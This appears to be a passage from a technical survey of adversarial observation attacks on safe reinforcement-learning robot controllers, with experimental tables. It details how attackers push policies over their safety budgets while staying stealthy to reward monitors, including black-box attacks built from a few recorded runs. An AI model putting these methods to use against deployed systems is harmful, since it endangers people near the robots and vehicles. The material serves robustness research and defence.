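One line of the proof in the paper's appendix wrongly assumes that the attacker defined by this critic score also maximises the immediate cost plus the discounted future cost *under attack*. At the gate, this attacker's actual cost is 1, but the maximum is 9, because the attacker would keep the robot in the lane if the robot ever got there. The actual cost equals the maximum for the true worst attacker, but not in general for the implemented one.

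The experiments also suggest that the implemented maximum-cost attack is not the worst possible. On Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the undefended policy's cost to 121, compared with 66 for the maximum-cost attack. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the maximum-cost attack. In five of six tasks, the average cost of these policies was below the budget of 5 under that attack but above it under the maximum-reward attack. On Drone-Run, the two costs were 3.0 and 13.5. Discounting would bring some of the higher costs below 5, but the Drone-Run cost would still be at least 8.

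The paper makes a weaker claim for training against the maximum-reward attacker. If a policy stays within the budget under the true version of that attacker, no allowed perturbation can make it earn more reward than the best safe policy. A perturbation could still make it exceed the budget while earning less reward.

Maximising the unattacked critic amounts to the first round of policy iteration, a standard way to solve decision problems, starting from an attacker that always reports the true state. With a perfect critic and an exhaustive search, the result is at least as harmful as no attack. A second round would re-estimate the costs under the new attacker and maximise them. In the robot example, this second round finds the worst attacker, because switching the motor off at the gate now has an estimated cost of 9. Liu and colleagues keep updating their critics during training under attack,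 but they still compute each update as if the policy will see the next state correctly.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Treating the attacker's problem as a reinforcement learning task gives a closer approximation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a second neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which they clip to the allowed limit. The policy acts on the perturbed state, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. PPO updates the attacker's network over many runs, so the attacker can learn to do less damage immediately in order to do more later. The attacker needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients.

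They tested the method on ordinary PPO policies for four simulated robots, without a separate cost, and compared it with an earlier attack that uses a reward critic. The table gives average rewards.

| Robot | No attack | Critic-based attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | −660 |

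On three of the robots, the critic-based attack left the policy with more than three quarters of its reward. The learned attacker made the ant and the cheetah run backwards. It also exposed weaknesses in policies that already had a defence. An Ant policy trained to react smoothly to small changes in its observations earned a reward of 4,292 without an attack, 4,805 under the critic-based attack and 2,511 under the learned attacker.

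An attacker aimed at safety would be trained to maximize the cost instead of the negative reward. The cost it causes is a lower bound on the worst case, because training may not find the best attack. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks and report the most damaging result from several training settings. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each policy needs its own attacker.

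### Choosing the policy as well

When the policy is no longer fixed, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 using an example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. Only the second action earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and only the first action does in states 2 and 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 100.

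In this example, no policy is best from every state under attack. The best policy without an attacker earns 100 from every state, but under attack it earns 0, because the attacker always shows it a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that chooses actions at random earns 50 from every state, attacked or not, because it ignores its observations. Always taking the first action earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. A policy that is best everywhere would have to match that 100, so it would always have to take the first action on seeing state 2 or 3. But then the attacker could show it state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and it would earn 0 from state 1, where the random policy earns 50.

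The robust constrained problem can still have a solution, because the goal in a CMDP is only the best average return over a given distribution of starting states. In a finite problem, a policy that achieves this exists as long as some policy meets the constraint and the objective is the reward either without attack or under the attacker that is worst for reward. Which policy is best depends on where runs start. In the example, choosing at random beats always taking the first action if more than half of the runs start in state 1.

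Memory can help the policy. If the attacker is fixed and only the policy varies, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which observations depend on the true state with known probabilities but do not fully reveal it. For example, if the robot's first reading is "bay" but it remembers starting at the gate, it can tell that the reading is false because it has not moved yet.

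Zhang and colleagues tried this in a small grid world in 2021, using exact tables instead of neural networks. An attacker that shifted the reported position by one cell made the best memoryless policy walk into a trap repeatedly. They then computed a policy with eight internal memory states against the same attacker, and it reached its goal with almost no loss. That policy might still fail against a different attacker. Each possible attacker creates its own partially observable problem, and the full problem is to find a single policy that does well in the worst of them.

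McMahan and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best reply. They show that the best defence generally depends on the history of observations, and that computing even a nearly optimal one is NP-hard. The problem remains hard when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. However, the defender can compute the best defence against a purely hostile attacker in polynomial time if the defender sees the true state and the attacker can tamper only with states, actions or rewards.

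An agent can avoid the difficulty by staying where observations are reliable. In a 10-by-10 grid with lava, McMahan and colleagues let the attacker interfere only in two corner regions. False observations there led the policy that is best without an attack into lava, reducing its value from 3 to −100. A policy that passed between those regions kept a value of 3.

Memory alone did not make neural network policies robust. In the 2021 experiments, an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, scored −886 on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack tried, compared with −660 for an ordinary network. When both kinds of network were trained against learned attackers, the LSTM did better on all four robots. On Walker2d, it kept a reward of 3,219 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,213 for the ordinary network.

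### When a price on cost gives a different answer

PPO-Lagrangian replaces the limit on cost with a penalty on cost, weighted by $\lambda$. In an ordinary CMDP, the resulting Lagrangian problem has the same value as the constrained one. This property, called strong duality, follows from the coin-toss argument in the previous section.

Ma and colleagues show that strong duality can fail when the dynamics are uncertain. In their example, an agent earns reward in one state but must spend some time in another. One action keeps it where it is, and the other moves it to the other state with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is a probability of 0.75, while the worst case for the constraint is 0.25. No policy can meet the paper's constraint threshold, but with a feasible threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, its formulas give a value of 1.727 for the best memoryless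 policy and 1.755 for the Lagrangian problem.

Their theorem does not cover false observations, but the same failure occurs with them. Take a run with at most two steps and no discounting. At the first step, continuing costs 1 and stopping ends the run. At the second step, continuing earns 1 and stopping earns nothing. The budget for expected cost is 0.5. Without an attacker, the best policy continues with probability 0.5 at the first step and always continues at the second, for an expected reward of 0.5.

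Now let the attacker make either step look like the other, and measure reward and cost each under its own worst attacker. A memoryless policy gains nothing from treating the two observations differently, because the attacker for reward would always show the one that makes continuing less likely, and the attacker for cost the one that makes it more likely. If the policy continues with probability $q$ on either observation, its cost is $q$ and its reward is $q^2$. The budget allows $q = 0.5$, for a reward of 0.25. The Lagrangian problem has a value of 0.5, reached at $\lambda = 1$:

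$$q^2 - \lambda(q - 0.5) = \begin{cases} 0.5 & q = 0 \\ 0.25 & q = 0.5 \\ 0.5 & q = 1. \end{cases}$$

No value of $\lambda$ makes $q = 0.5$ the preferred choice. As $\lambda$ rises past 1, the best policy switches from always continuing, which exceeds the budget, to never continuing, which earns no reward.

A policy that can remember a coin toss closes the gap by always continuing in half of the runs and always stopping in the other half. It earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, and the attacker cannot change this because neither behaviour depends on the observation. The same method reaches 1.755 in Ma and colleagues' example. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained have no such memory, so the Lagrange multiplier on cost could in principle lead training to the wrong policy. Neither paper measures the size of the gap on a robot task, and Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not by itself prevent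 a Lagrangian method from finding the best policy.

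## Attacks that use the policy's own reward and cost estimates

An attacker who has a policy's network and critics can search for the false observation that leads to the most harmful action. Liu and colleagues built two such attacks, one guided by estimated cost and one by estimated reward, and compared them with three simpler attacks on six simulated robot tasks. Both of their attacks pushed every undefended policy well over its cost budget. On four tasks the policy's reward stayed about the same or rose. On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle the reward fell by at least a third, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed.

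### Five ways to choose a false observation

All five attackers can change each coordinate of the observation by up to $\epsilon$. The simplest attacker draws each change uniformly at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It doesn't optimize any objective and needs no knowledge of the policy.

The action-difference attack, or MAD, comes from the 2020 work of Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to lower a policy's reward. It looks for the false observation $\tilde s$ that changes the policy's action distribution the most. The measure is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. For Gaussian policies whose spread does not depend on the state, it reduces to

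$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right] = \sum_i \frac{\left(\mu_i(\tilde s) - \mu_i(s)\right)^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and spread of action coordinate $i$. MAD needs the policy's gradients but no critic. The divergence is zero at the true observation, which is also its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and plain gradient ascent would never leave the starting point. The search therefore adds random noise at each of its 60 steps.

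Liu and colleagues also tested adaptive MAD, a version that attacks only in high-risk states. One odd action is more likely to push a car out of its corridor when the car is already near the edge. The attacker uses a cost critic that predicts future cost from the state alone, sorts a batch of states by this prediction, and perturbs the observation only in the riskiest states, which are the top tenth in the paper's setting. This version needs both the policy's gradients and the cost critic.

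The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks have a preferred direction. They choose

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\left[Q_c^\pi(s,a)\right], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\left[Q_r^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

with $\tilde s$ restricted to the allowed cube. Both use the projected gradient ascent described earlier, and only the critic differs. The search stops early once the score and the observation barely change. Xu and colleagues repeat the minus sign in Liu and colleagues' published update, which would make the search descend. Costs rose in both sets of experiments, so the code presumably climbs.

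The critic scores the action at the true state $s$, while the policy sees the false one. Liu and colleagues give a practical reason, which is that the critic may be unreliable at unfamiliar states. A more basic reason is that the action takes effect in the true state. If the car is travelling at 1.45 and the attacker shows the policy 1.35, the extra throttle will act on a car travelling at 1.45.

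These two attacks require the policy's gradients, its critics and unlimited queries to it, according to a comparison of observation attacks by Fan and colleagues. The attacker must also know the true state at every step. A stolen PPO-Lagrangian policy would not be enough on its own, because the algorithm does not train critics that score individual actions. Liu and colleagues trained such critics separately for the attacks, using stored transitions.

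### Effectiveness and reward stealthiness

Liu and colleagues judge an attacker $\nu$ by two differences:

$$J_E(\nu,\pi) = V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} - V_c^\pi, \qquad J_S(\nu,\pi) = V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} - V_r^\pi.$$

An attack is effective if it raises the cost ($J_E > 0$) and stealthy if it does not lower the reward ($J_S \geq 0$). This definition of effectiveness is weak, since an attack that raises the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 meets it even when the budget is 5. A more useful test is whether the cost exceeds the budget.

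The case for stealthiness is that operators can often monitor progress, such as speed or distance to the goal, but may learn of a safety problem only when the robot hits something. A sharp drop in reward could warn them in time. The definition ignores increases in reward because operators usually set a minimum for performance but no maximum, so a vehicle that arrives early may not look faulty the way a late one does.

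This definition allows an attack to raise the reward by any amount but not to lower it. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) relaxes the limit on losses and counts an attack as stealthy if the reward falls by no more than a tolerated amount. A two-sided test that also flagged unusually high reward would catch some of the most damaging attacks on these tasks.

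### Why lowering reward can leave a policy safe

On the Run tasks, a robot that earns less reward is usually moving more slowly, which keeps it further from its speed limit. Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack that minimises the reward critic's score. The undefended Car-Run policy lost 65 of its 561 reward, and its cost fell to zero. On Ant-Run, the reward fell by 180 and the cost fell to 0.03. On Drone-Run and Ant-Circle, the reward fell substantially while the cost stayed within the budget.

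MAD can have the same effect by accident, because it looks for a large change in action, whatever the direction. Suppose the car's throttle would normally be 0.6 and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. MAD moves it to 0.2 because that is the larger change, and the car slows down. On Car-Run, MAD cut the reward to 501 and left the average cost at 0.04, far lower than under random noise.

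The best safe policy cannot earn more reward than usual without exceeding its cost budget. Liu and colleagues therefore state a guarantee that the maximum-reward attack makes this policy violate its budget, provided $\epsilon$ is large enough for the attack to raise the reward. The guarantee does not cover trained policies, which are not optimal, but the tasks still link reward to cost. On Run, both increase with speed, and on Circle, the path that earns reward leads out of the safe strip.

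The link between reward and cost is weaker on Circle when reward falls. A robot can lose reward by slowing down, which is safe, or by drifting away from the circle, which may take it over a boundary. Liu and colleagues' table for the minimum-reward attack omits Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the two tasks on which low reward and high cost appeared together under other attacks.

### Results on six robot tasks

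In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with five random seeds per task and ran each policy for 50 episodes under every attack. They kept the policy weights and environment seeds fixed across attacks. Each entry below gives average reward followed by average episode cost. The cost budget is 5.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | Steps per run | No attack | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
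|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 200 | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 100 | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 200 | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 300 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 300 | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

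The clearest case is Car-Run, where the car committed safety violations on 92% of its steps and probably spent the other 16 steps picking up speed. The two attacks gave almost identical results, as expected on a task where driving faster raises both reward and cost. Drone-Run was similar, with an average cost of 79.0 and a standard deviation of zero under the maximum-cost attack.

On Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the cost from 1.3 to 121, while the reward rose by 11 points. The standard deviation of the attacked reward was 26, so the increase may be noise, but the reward does not appear to have fallen. On Ant-Circle, the same attack raised the reward by 24%.

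The maximum-reward attack met the paper's definition of stealthy on four tasks, while the maximum-cost attack met it only on Car-Run. However, the maximum-cost attack lowered the reward by less than 2% on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, a drop few operators would notice. An alarm for reward changes of more than 5% in either direction would have detected the maximum-reward attack on Car-Run and Ant-Circle, but not on Drone-Run or Ant-Run.

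The claim that safety fails before reward therefore holds for both attacks on all three Run tasks and on Ant-Circle. It does not hold for either attack on Car-Circle, where reward fell by 34% to 44%, or on Drone-Circle, where it fell by 78% to 83%. The table has only one $\epsilon$ per task, so it shows whether reward was maintained at that $\epsilon$, but not whether safety or reward would fail first as $\epsilon$ grows.

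The simpler attacks complicate the picture:

| Task | Random | MAD | MAD in high-risk states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 |
| Drone-Run | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 |
| Ant-Run | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 |
| Car-Circle | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 |
| Drone-Circle | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 |

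On the two tasks where the critic-based attacks severely reduced the reward, simpler attacks exceeded the cost budget with less loss of reward. Random noise on Car-Circle reduced the policy's reward by about 10% and raised its cost to 30. MAD in high-risk states had a similar effect on Drone-Circle, where it raised the cost to 29, higher than either critic-based attack did. If a reward loss of about 10% goes unnoticed, then on every task at least one of the five attacks exceeded the budget unnoticed.

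Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that MAD fails to raise cost and that restricting it to high-risk states makes it stronger. Ordinary MAD caused heavy violations on both drone tasks and produced more cost than the restricted version on three of the six tasks. The restricted version produced less cost than random noise on three tasks, perhaps because it leaves most observations unchanged.

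Liu and colleagues' project page has videos of the Car-Circle policy under each attack. The car crosses the boundaries under the two critic-based attacks and high-risk MAD, but stays inside them under ordinary MAD and random noise. The random-noise video must show an unusually good run, since the average cost under random noise is 29.6. The average cost under ordinary MAD is 4.9 with a standard deviation of 24, so some runs probably had very high costs while most stayed safe.

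### Why the reward fell on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle

The attack designed to maximise reward instead reduced it by 83%, which is odd. With an accurate critic and a thorough search, this attack cannot lower the expected discounted reward, for the same reason that the maximum-cost attack cannot lower the cost under those conditions. The experiments count all steps equally instead of discounting later ones, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but a loss this large still suggests that the critic was badly wrong or the search failed.

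The critic is the more likely cause. It learned from states that the policy visits in training, and an attack at every step soon moves the robot away from those states. The first few false observations may lead to actions that do earn more reward, but the critic's estimates become unreliable once the robot is off its usual path.

Early termination may also explain much of the Drone-Circle result. Without an attack, the drone earns about 2.4 reward per step. Under the maximum-cost attack its average total reward is 153, which it would collect in 65 steps at that rate. The cost of 24 would mean violations on about 37% of steps if the average run ended that early, but on 8% if the drone instead flew slowly or far from the circle for all 300 steps. Liu and colleagues do not report how long the runs lasted, so their averages fit either explanation.

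There is indirect evidence for crashes. Fan and colleagues tested a Drone-Circle policy that Liu and colleagues had released, and nearly all its runs ended early at the largest $\epsilon$. Its episode cost reached 55 at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and then fell as more runs ended early. But Fan and colleagues used their own attack, so their result shows that this drone can crash under observation errors, not that it did so in the original experiment. Rewards in the original experiment also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 150, as one would expect if the drone crashed early in some runs and late or never in others.

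A crash is a less plausible explanation for Car-Circle, where the robot drives on the ground. Under the maximum-reward attack, the car incurred an average cost of 89, so its runs lasted at least 89 steps on average. It more probably left the safe strip and moved away from the circle, which reduced its reward and added cost.

### When the reward critic is the better guide

The maximum-reward attack caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. A plausible reason is that a well-trained PPO-Lagrangian policy rarely incurs cost, so its cost critic learns mostly from zero-cost steps. Reward arrives at every step, which gives the reward critic far more to learn from.

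Liu and colleagues also combined the two scores with different weights. On Car-Circle, weighting the cost score three times as heavily as the reward score produced an average cost of 85, compared with 39 for the cost score alone. Equal weights gave 78, and weighting the reward score three times as heavily as the cost score gave 75. Standard deviations between runs were large, at 36 to 41. On Car-Run, every mixture gave a cost of 184. Liu and colleagues found no clear trend across the weights and suspect that the better attack depends on which critic is more accurate.

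Their results for other training algorithms fit this suspicion. FOCOPS, like PPO-Lagrangian, learns only from runs of the current policy and does not need critics that score individual actions. CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian also reuse experience from earlier policies and train such critics as part of learning. The figures below again give reward and cost, here for Car-Circle at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
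|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| FOCOPS | 304 / 0.0 | 287 / 31 | 383 / 49 |
| CVPO | 412 / 0.0 | 311 / 98 | 330 / 52 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.1 | 414 / 1.0 | 342 / 113 | 329 / 44 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.01 | 437 / 0.9 | 309 / 93 | 314 / 35 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.001 | 437 / 1.2 | 261 / 66 | 383 / 54 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.0001 | 370 / 5.2 | 276 / 84 | 348 / 53 |

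Attacks using the reward critic caused more violations than attacks using the cost critic for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, while the reverse was true for CVPO and all four versions of SAC-Lagrangian. On Car-Run, the cost critic attack was again more effective against CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian, but the two attacks were about equally effective against the others. The pattern comes from two car tasks, and nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by measuring the critics' errors.

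Both attacks raised the average cost of every one of these algorithms to at least 14 on both tasks, nearly three times the budget. On Car-Run, every algorithm's reward also rose under both attacks, so monitoring reward would not have revealed the violations. On Car-Circle, reward fell in every case except that of the FOCOPS policy under the maximum-reward attack. That policy started with the lowest reward and gained 26%.

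That exception also shows that reward and cost are linked in cases the theory of tempting policies does not cover. The attacked FOCOPS policy's cost reached 49, although its reward of 383 did not by itself imply a violation, since PPO-Lagrangian earned 447 within the budget.

MAD's results for FOCOPS and CVPO also differed by task. On Car-Run, it lowered their reward and left their costs below 3. On Car-Circle, it raised the cost to 20 for FOCOPS and 49 for CVPO, and the CVPO policy lost over 40% of its reward. An attack that lowers reward can therefore also be unsafe if the robot loses reward by going to the wrong place.

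In a test on a real robot car, a cost critic also guided an attack poorly. Fan and colleagues adapted the maximum-cost attack to use a critic that predicts cost from the observation alone, because their policy had no critic that scored actions. They measured cost as the percentage of steps in a 300-step segment that the car either spent breaking limits or missed because it had left the track. Cost rose from 9% without an attack to 22.5% under the adapted attack. A version of MAD with access to the policy's gradients raised it to 84% and drove the car off the track in all five attempts.

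Fan and colleagues found that their cost critic's estimates barely varied within the allowed perturbations and that following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. The change of critic may have contributed to this result. An attacker who chooses false observations to maximise predicted cost is looking for a scene that appears dangerous, and a sensible policy slows down in response. The original attack avoids this problem by evaluating the action at the true state.

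### Later tests of the same attacks

Xu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian again on four tasks, with ten seeds, and attacked it with random noise, MAD and the maximum-cost attack. The maximum-cost attack raised both reward and cost on every task:

| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 / 7.8 | 904 / 76 |
| Ball-Run | 1,132 / 4.6 | 1,209 / 11 |
| Car-Circle | 175 / 0.2 | 197 / 26 |
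| Car-Run | 814 / 0.0 | 882 / 282 |

The retrained policy earned only 175 on Car-Circle without an attack, compared with 447 in the original, so it had much more to gain. This would explain why its reward rose under attack, which seems to contradict the original result. Together with the FOCOPS result, this suggests that attacks on Car-Circle are stealthy mainly against policies that perform the task poorly even without an attack.

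Some of Xu and colleagues' figures call for caution. Their Car-Run cost of 282 is impossible in the 200-step runs they list for training, since each step adds at most 1, so the test runs must have been longer. Their Ball-Run policy without an attack has the same mean cost (4.55) and standard deviation (6.58) as the original paper's Drone-Circle policy, which may be a copying error. On Ball-Run, MAD also produced a higher cost than the maximum-cost attack, 49 compared with 11. Xu and colleagues did not test the maximum-reward attack or either drone task, so the Drone-Circle result still has no direct replication.

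Claims about stealthiness also depend on the baseline. In Fan and colleagues' Drone-Run experiments, a policy earned a reward of 1,137 without an attack. Under an attack without access to the critics, its reward rose from 829 to 964 as $\epsilon$ increased, while its cost rose from 9 to 256. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that reward can hide worsening safety, but reward stayed below its unattacked level throughout, so none of these attacks was stealthy by Liu and colleagues' definition.

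In teams of robots, a maximum-cost attack on a few members may achieve little if the others compensate. Zhu and colleagues account for this by first choosing target actions for the compromised robots that maximise a critic's score, assuming the other robots respond in the way that lowers it most. The attack then searches for small observation errors that bring the compromised robots' actions close to those targets. They report that it caused higher costs than existing observation attacks and left the team's reward largely intact.

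Outside robotics, *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) tests all five attacks on a simulated controller for a hybrid car. The controller takes the battery's charge and the car's speed as input and sets the engine's power. Its reward is the negative of the fuel burned, and its cost measures how far the charge strays outside an allowed range. Yan and Sun trained it with four seeds on a standard 10.93 km driving cycle and set $\epsilon$ to 0.015.

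The maximum-reward attack reduced fuel use from 334 g to 330 g and raised the cost from 3.8 to 10.3, probably because the car drew more on its battery. The maximum-cost attack left fuel use unchanged and raised the cost only to 5.3, and random noise had almost no effect. MAD made the car burn slightly more fuel and lowered the cost to 2.6. The costs varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 under the maximum-reward attack. Still, the pattern resembles Car-Run, where raising the reward also harmed safety the most and MAD did not harm it.

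## Attacks without access to the policy, and backdoors planted in training

An attacker without access to the policy or its critics can train substitutes and search for harmful observations on those. In simulation, Fan and colleagues used this method to push policies far over their cost budgets, with only 20 recorded safe runs and a copy of the task to learn from. The substitutes do not always resemble the real policy closely enough, and in some conditions random noise did more harm than the attack. An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a weakness in the policy instead of searching for one.

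### What the attacker has to know

To attack a finished policy, the attacker must at least be able to replace the robot's observation before the policy acts on it. For every attack below except random noise, the attacker must also read the true observation first. The attacks differ in their other requirements. In the table, a query means that the attacker picks an observation and sees what the policy does with it, and a copy of the task is a simulator in which the attacker can train other policies.

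| Attack | Access to the policy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | None |
| Action-difference (MAD) | Gradients, queries | None |
| Maximum-cost and maximum-reward, original form | Gradients, critics, queries | None |
| Copying the policy from its answers | Queries | None |
| Temporal-logic attack, full knowledge | Gradients, queries | Written safety rule, dynamics |
| Temporal-logic attack, black-box | None | Written safety rule, copy of the task |
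| Rule-mining attack, black-box | None | Recordings with costs, general form of the rule, copy of the task |
| Demonstration-guided attack | None | 20 recorded safe runs, copy of the task with its reward |

The full-knowledge version of temporal-logic attacks needs gradients and queries, but the black-box version does not. In their comparison, Fan and colleagues describe temporal-logic attacks as always needing both.

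### Attacking through a written safety rule

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the exact rule that guided the policy's training. The article extends their 2024 conference paper of the same title. The rules are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For a robot that has to reach a goal and avoid hazards, the rule is

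$$\Phi = F(d_g < r_g) \wedge G(d_c > r_c).$$

$F$ means "eventually" and $G$ means "always". The robot's distances to the goal and to the nearest hazard are $d_g$ and $d_c$, and the radii of the goal and hazard are $r_g$ and $r_c$. Each part of the rule has a robustness value, which is the margin by which it holds. For "always" this is the smallest margin at any time, for "eventually" it is the largest, and for "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' values. If the robot's smallest distance to a hazard of radius 0.2 is 0.25, the safety part has a robustness of 0.05. A negative value means a violation.

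An attack that lowers the reward can leave the robot safe because training uses the robustness of the whole rule as the reward. Until the robot reaches its goal, the goal part is negative and the safety part is positive, so the reward equals the goal part and the attack only keeps the robot away from its goal.

The attack by Jiang and colleagues first finds a harmful action, then searches for a false observation that brings the policy's action as close to it as possible. An attacker who knows the dynamics uses them to find the action that would most reduce the safety margin at the next step. An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics trains a second policy on the reversed rule, so that "always avoid hazards" becomes "eventually hit one", and uses that policy's action as the harmful one. An attacker who doesn't know the original policy trains a stand-in for it on the original rule, and the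 black-box attacker, who knows neither, trains both.

The table gives the share of runs with a violation at $\epsilon = 0.10$, from 500 runs per condition. Without an attack, the share was below 2% on every task. The last column gives the best result among three attacks that have no access to the policy and aim at reward or at a large change in action.

| Task | Full knowledge | Only policy known | Only dynamics known | Black-box | Best other attack |
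|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 45.0% | 34.2% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 7.2% |
| Car-Circle | 84.2% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| DC motor | 33.6% | 28.4% | 22.8% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Bicycle | 44.8% | 38.0% | 35.0% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

The black-box attack is the most effective of the attacks without access to the policy, but only by a small margin on the motor. On Car-Circle, losing access to either the policy or the dynamics removes most of the attack's effect.

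The temporal-logic attack loses its advantage when compared with an attack that also targets safety. Jiang and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian and three other constrained algorithms, and included a maximum-cost attack that used a critic they had trained themselves. This attack caused violations in more runs than the black-box temporal-logic attack in 31 of 32 conditions. Against PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Circle at $\epsilon = 0.10$, the maximum-cost attack caused violations in 47.5% of runs, compared with 19.4% for the black-box temporal-logic attack and 47.6% for the full-knowledge version. A maximum-cost attack can therefore work without the policy's own critic. It possibly does better than the black-box temporal-logic attack because the latter aims for a single harmful action, which may be out of reach within the perturbation limit, and the nearest reachable action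 need not be very harmful, whereas the maximum-cost attack compares the actions it can cause.

The paper's test for stealth is also easy to pass. It requires that the false observations make the robot appear closer to its goal than it is, so a monitor that reads the same falsified sensors would miss the attack. Anyone watching the robot itself would notice the full-knowledge attack at $\epsilon = 0.15$, which cut the share of Point-Goal runs that reached the goal from over 95% to about 20%.

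Reward-lowering attacks work better when the task is to stay safe. In Cart-Pole, a cart has to balance a pole and remain near the centre of its track. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, an attacker trained to lower the reward made every run violate this requirement, while 54% of runs still satisfied it under the black-box temporal-logic attack.

### Working out the rule from recordings

An attacker who lacks the exact rule may be able to infer it. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, start from a template such as "the robot's position always stays between two bounds". An algorithm then tightens the bounds until they fit closely around the recorded safe runs. From 100 runs of 1,000 steps, it placed two walls at −1.009 and 1.009, close to their true positions of −1 and 1. For a swimming robot with a speed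 limit of 0.2282, it estimated a limit of 0.2265. The attacker has to write the template by hand and know the cost of each recorded step to discard the unsafe runs.

The attack perturbs observations only when the safety margin is among the lowest tenth of its last 20 values. With full knowledge of the policy and dynamics, it raised the average cost above 400 on the task with two walls. The black-box version was far weaker, although the paper describes it as significantly better than the baselines. At the largest perturbation on that task, it scored 0.01 for cost per unit of perturbation, the same as random noise, while the full-knowledge version scored 0.57.

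Poor stand-ins may explain some of this weakness. The real swimmer policy had an average cost of 3.7 without an attack, while the stand-in had 162, even though the inferred rule was nearly exact. A stand-in that behaves so differently is unlikely to react to false observations as the real policy does.

### Attacking from 20 safe runs

Fan and colleagues' demonstration-guided attack needs no rule, template or cost labels. The attacker has 20 recordings of a safe policy at work, which total 6,000 steps on the Bullet tasks, and builds three models.

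The first is a constraint score $\hat c$. The attacker trains a new policy, the learner, in a copy of the task, and fits a network to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for observations from the learner's runs. The learner is a PPO-Lagrangian agent that earns the task's reward and treats a positive score as cost. The two take turns: the learner runs, the score adapts to the new runs, and the learner improves under the new score. With unlimited data, the best score for an observation $o$ would be

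$$\hat c(o) = \frac{p_L(o) - p_E(o)}{p_L(o) + p_E(o)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_L$ are the frequencies with which the safe policy and the learner encounter $o$. An observation that the learner encounters four times as often scores 0.6. Strictly, the score measures what is unusual for the safe policy, which is not the same as what is unsafe. The two overlap because a learner in pursuit of reward tends to go where the safe policy does not.

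The learner also serves as the second model, the stand-in policy $\hat\pi$. It trains for only 12,000 steps, compared with the four million that Liu and colleagues used on Car-Run, so it probably drives much worse than the real policy. But it only has to respond to observation errors in a similar direction to the real policy. The third model, $f$, is trained only on the recordings and predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.

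At every step, the attacker searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$\hat c\left(f\left(o_t,\, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\right)\right).$$

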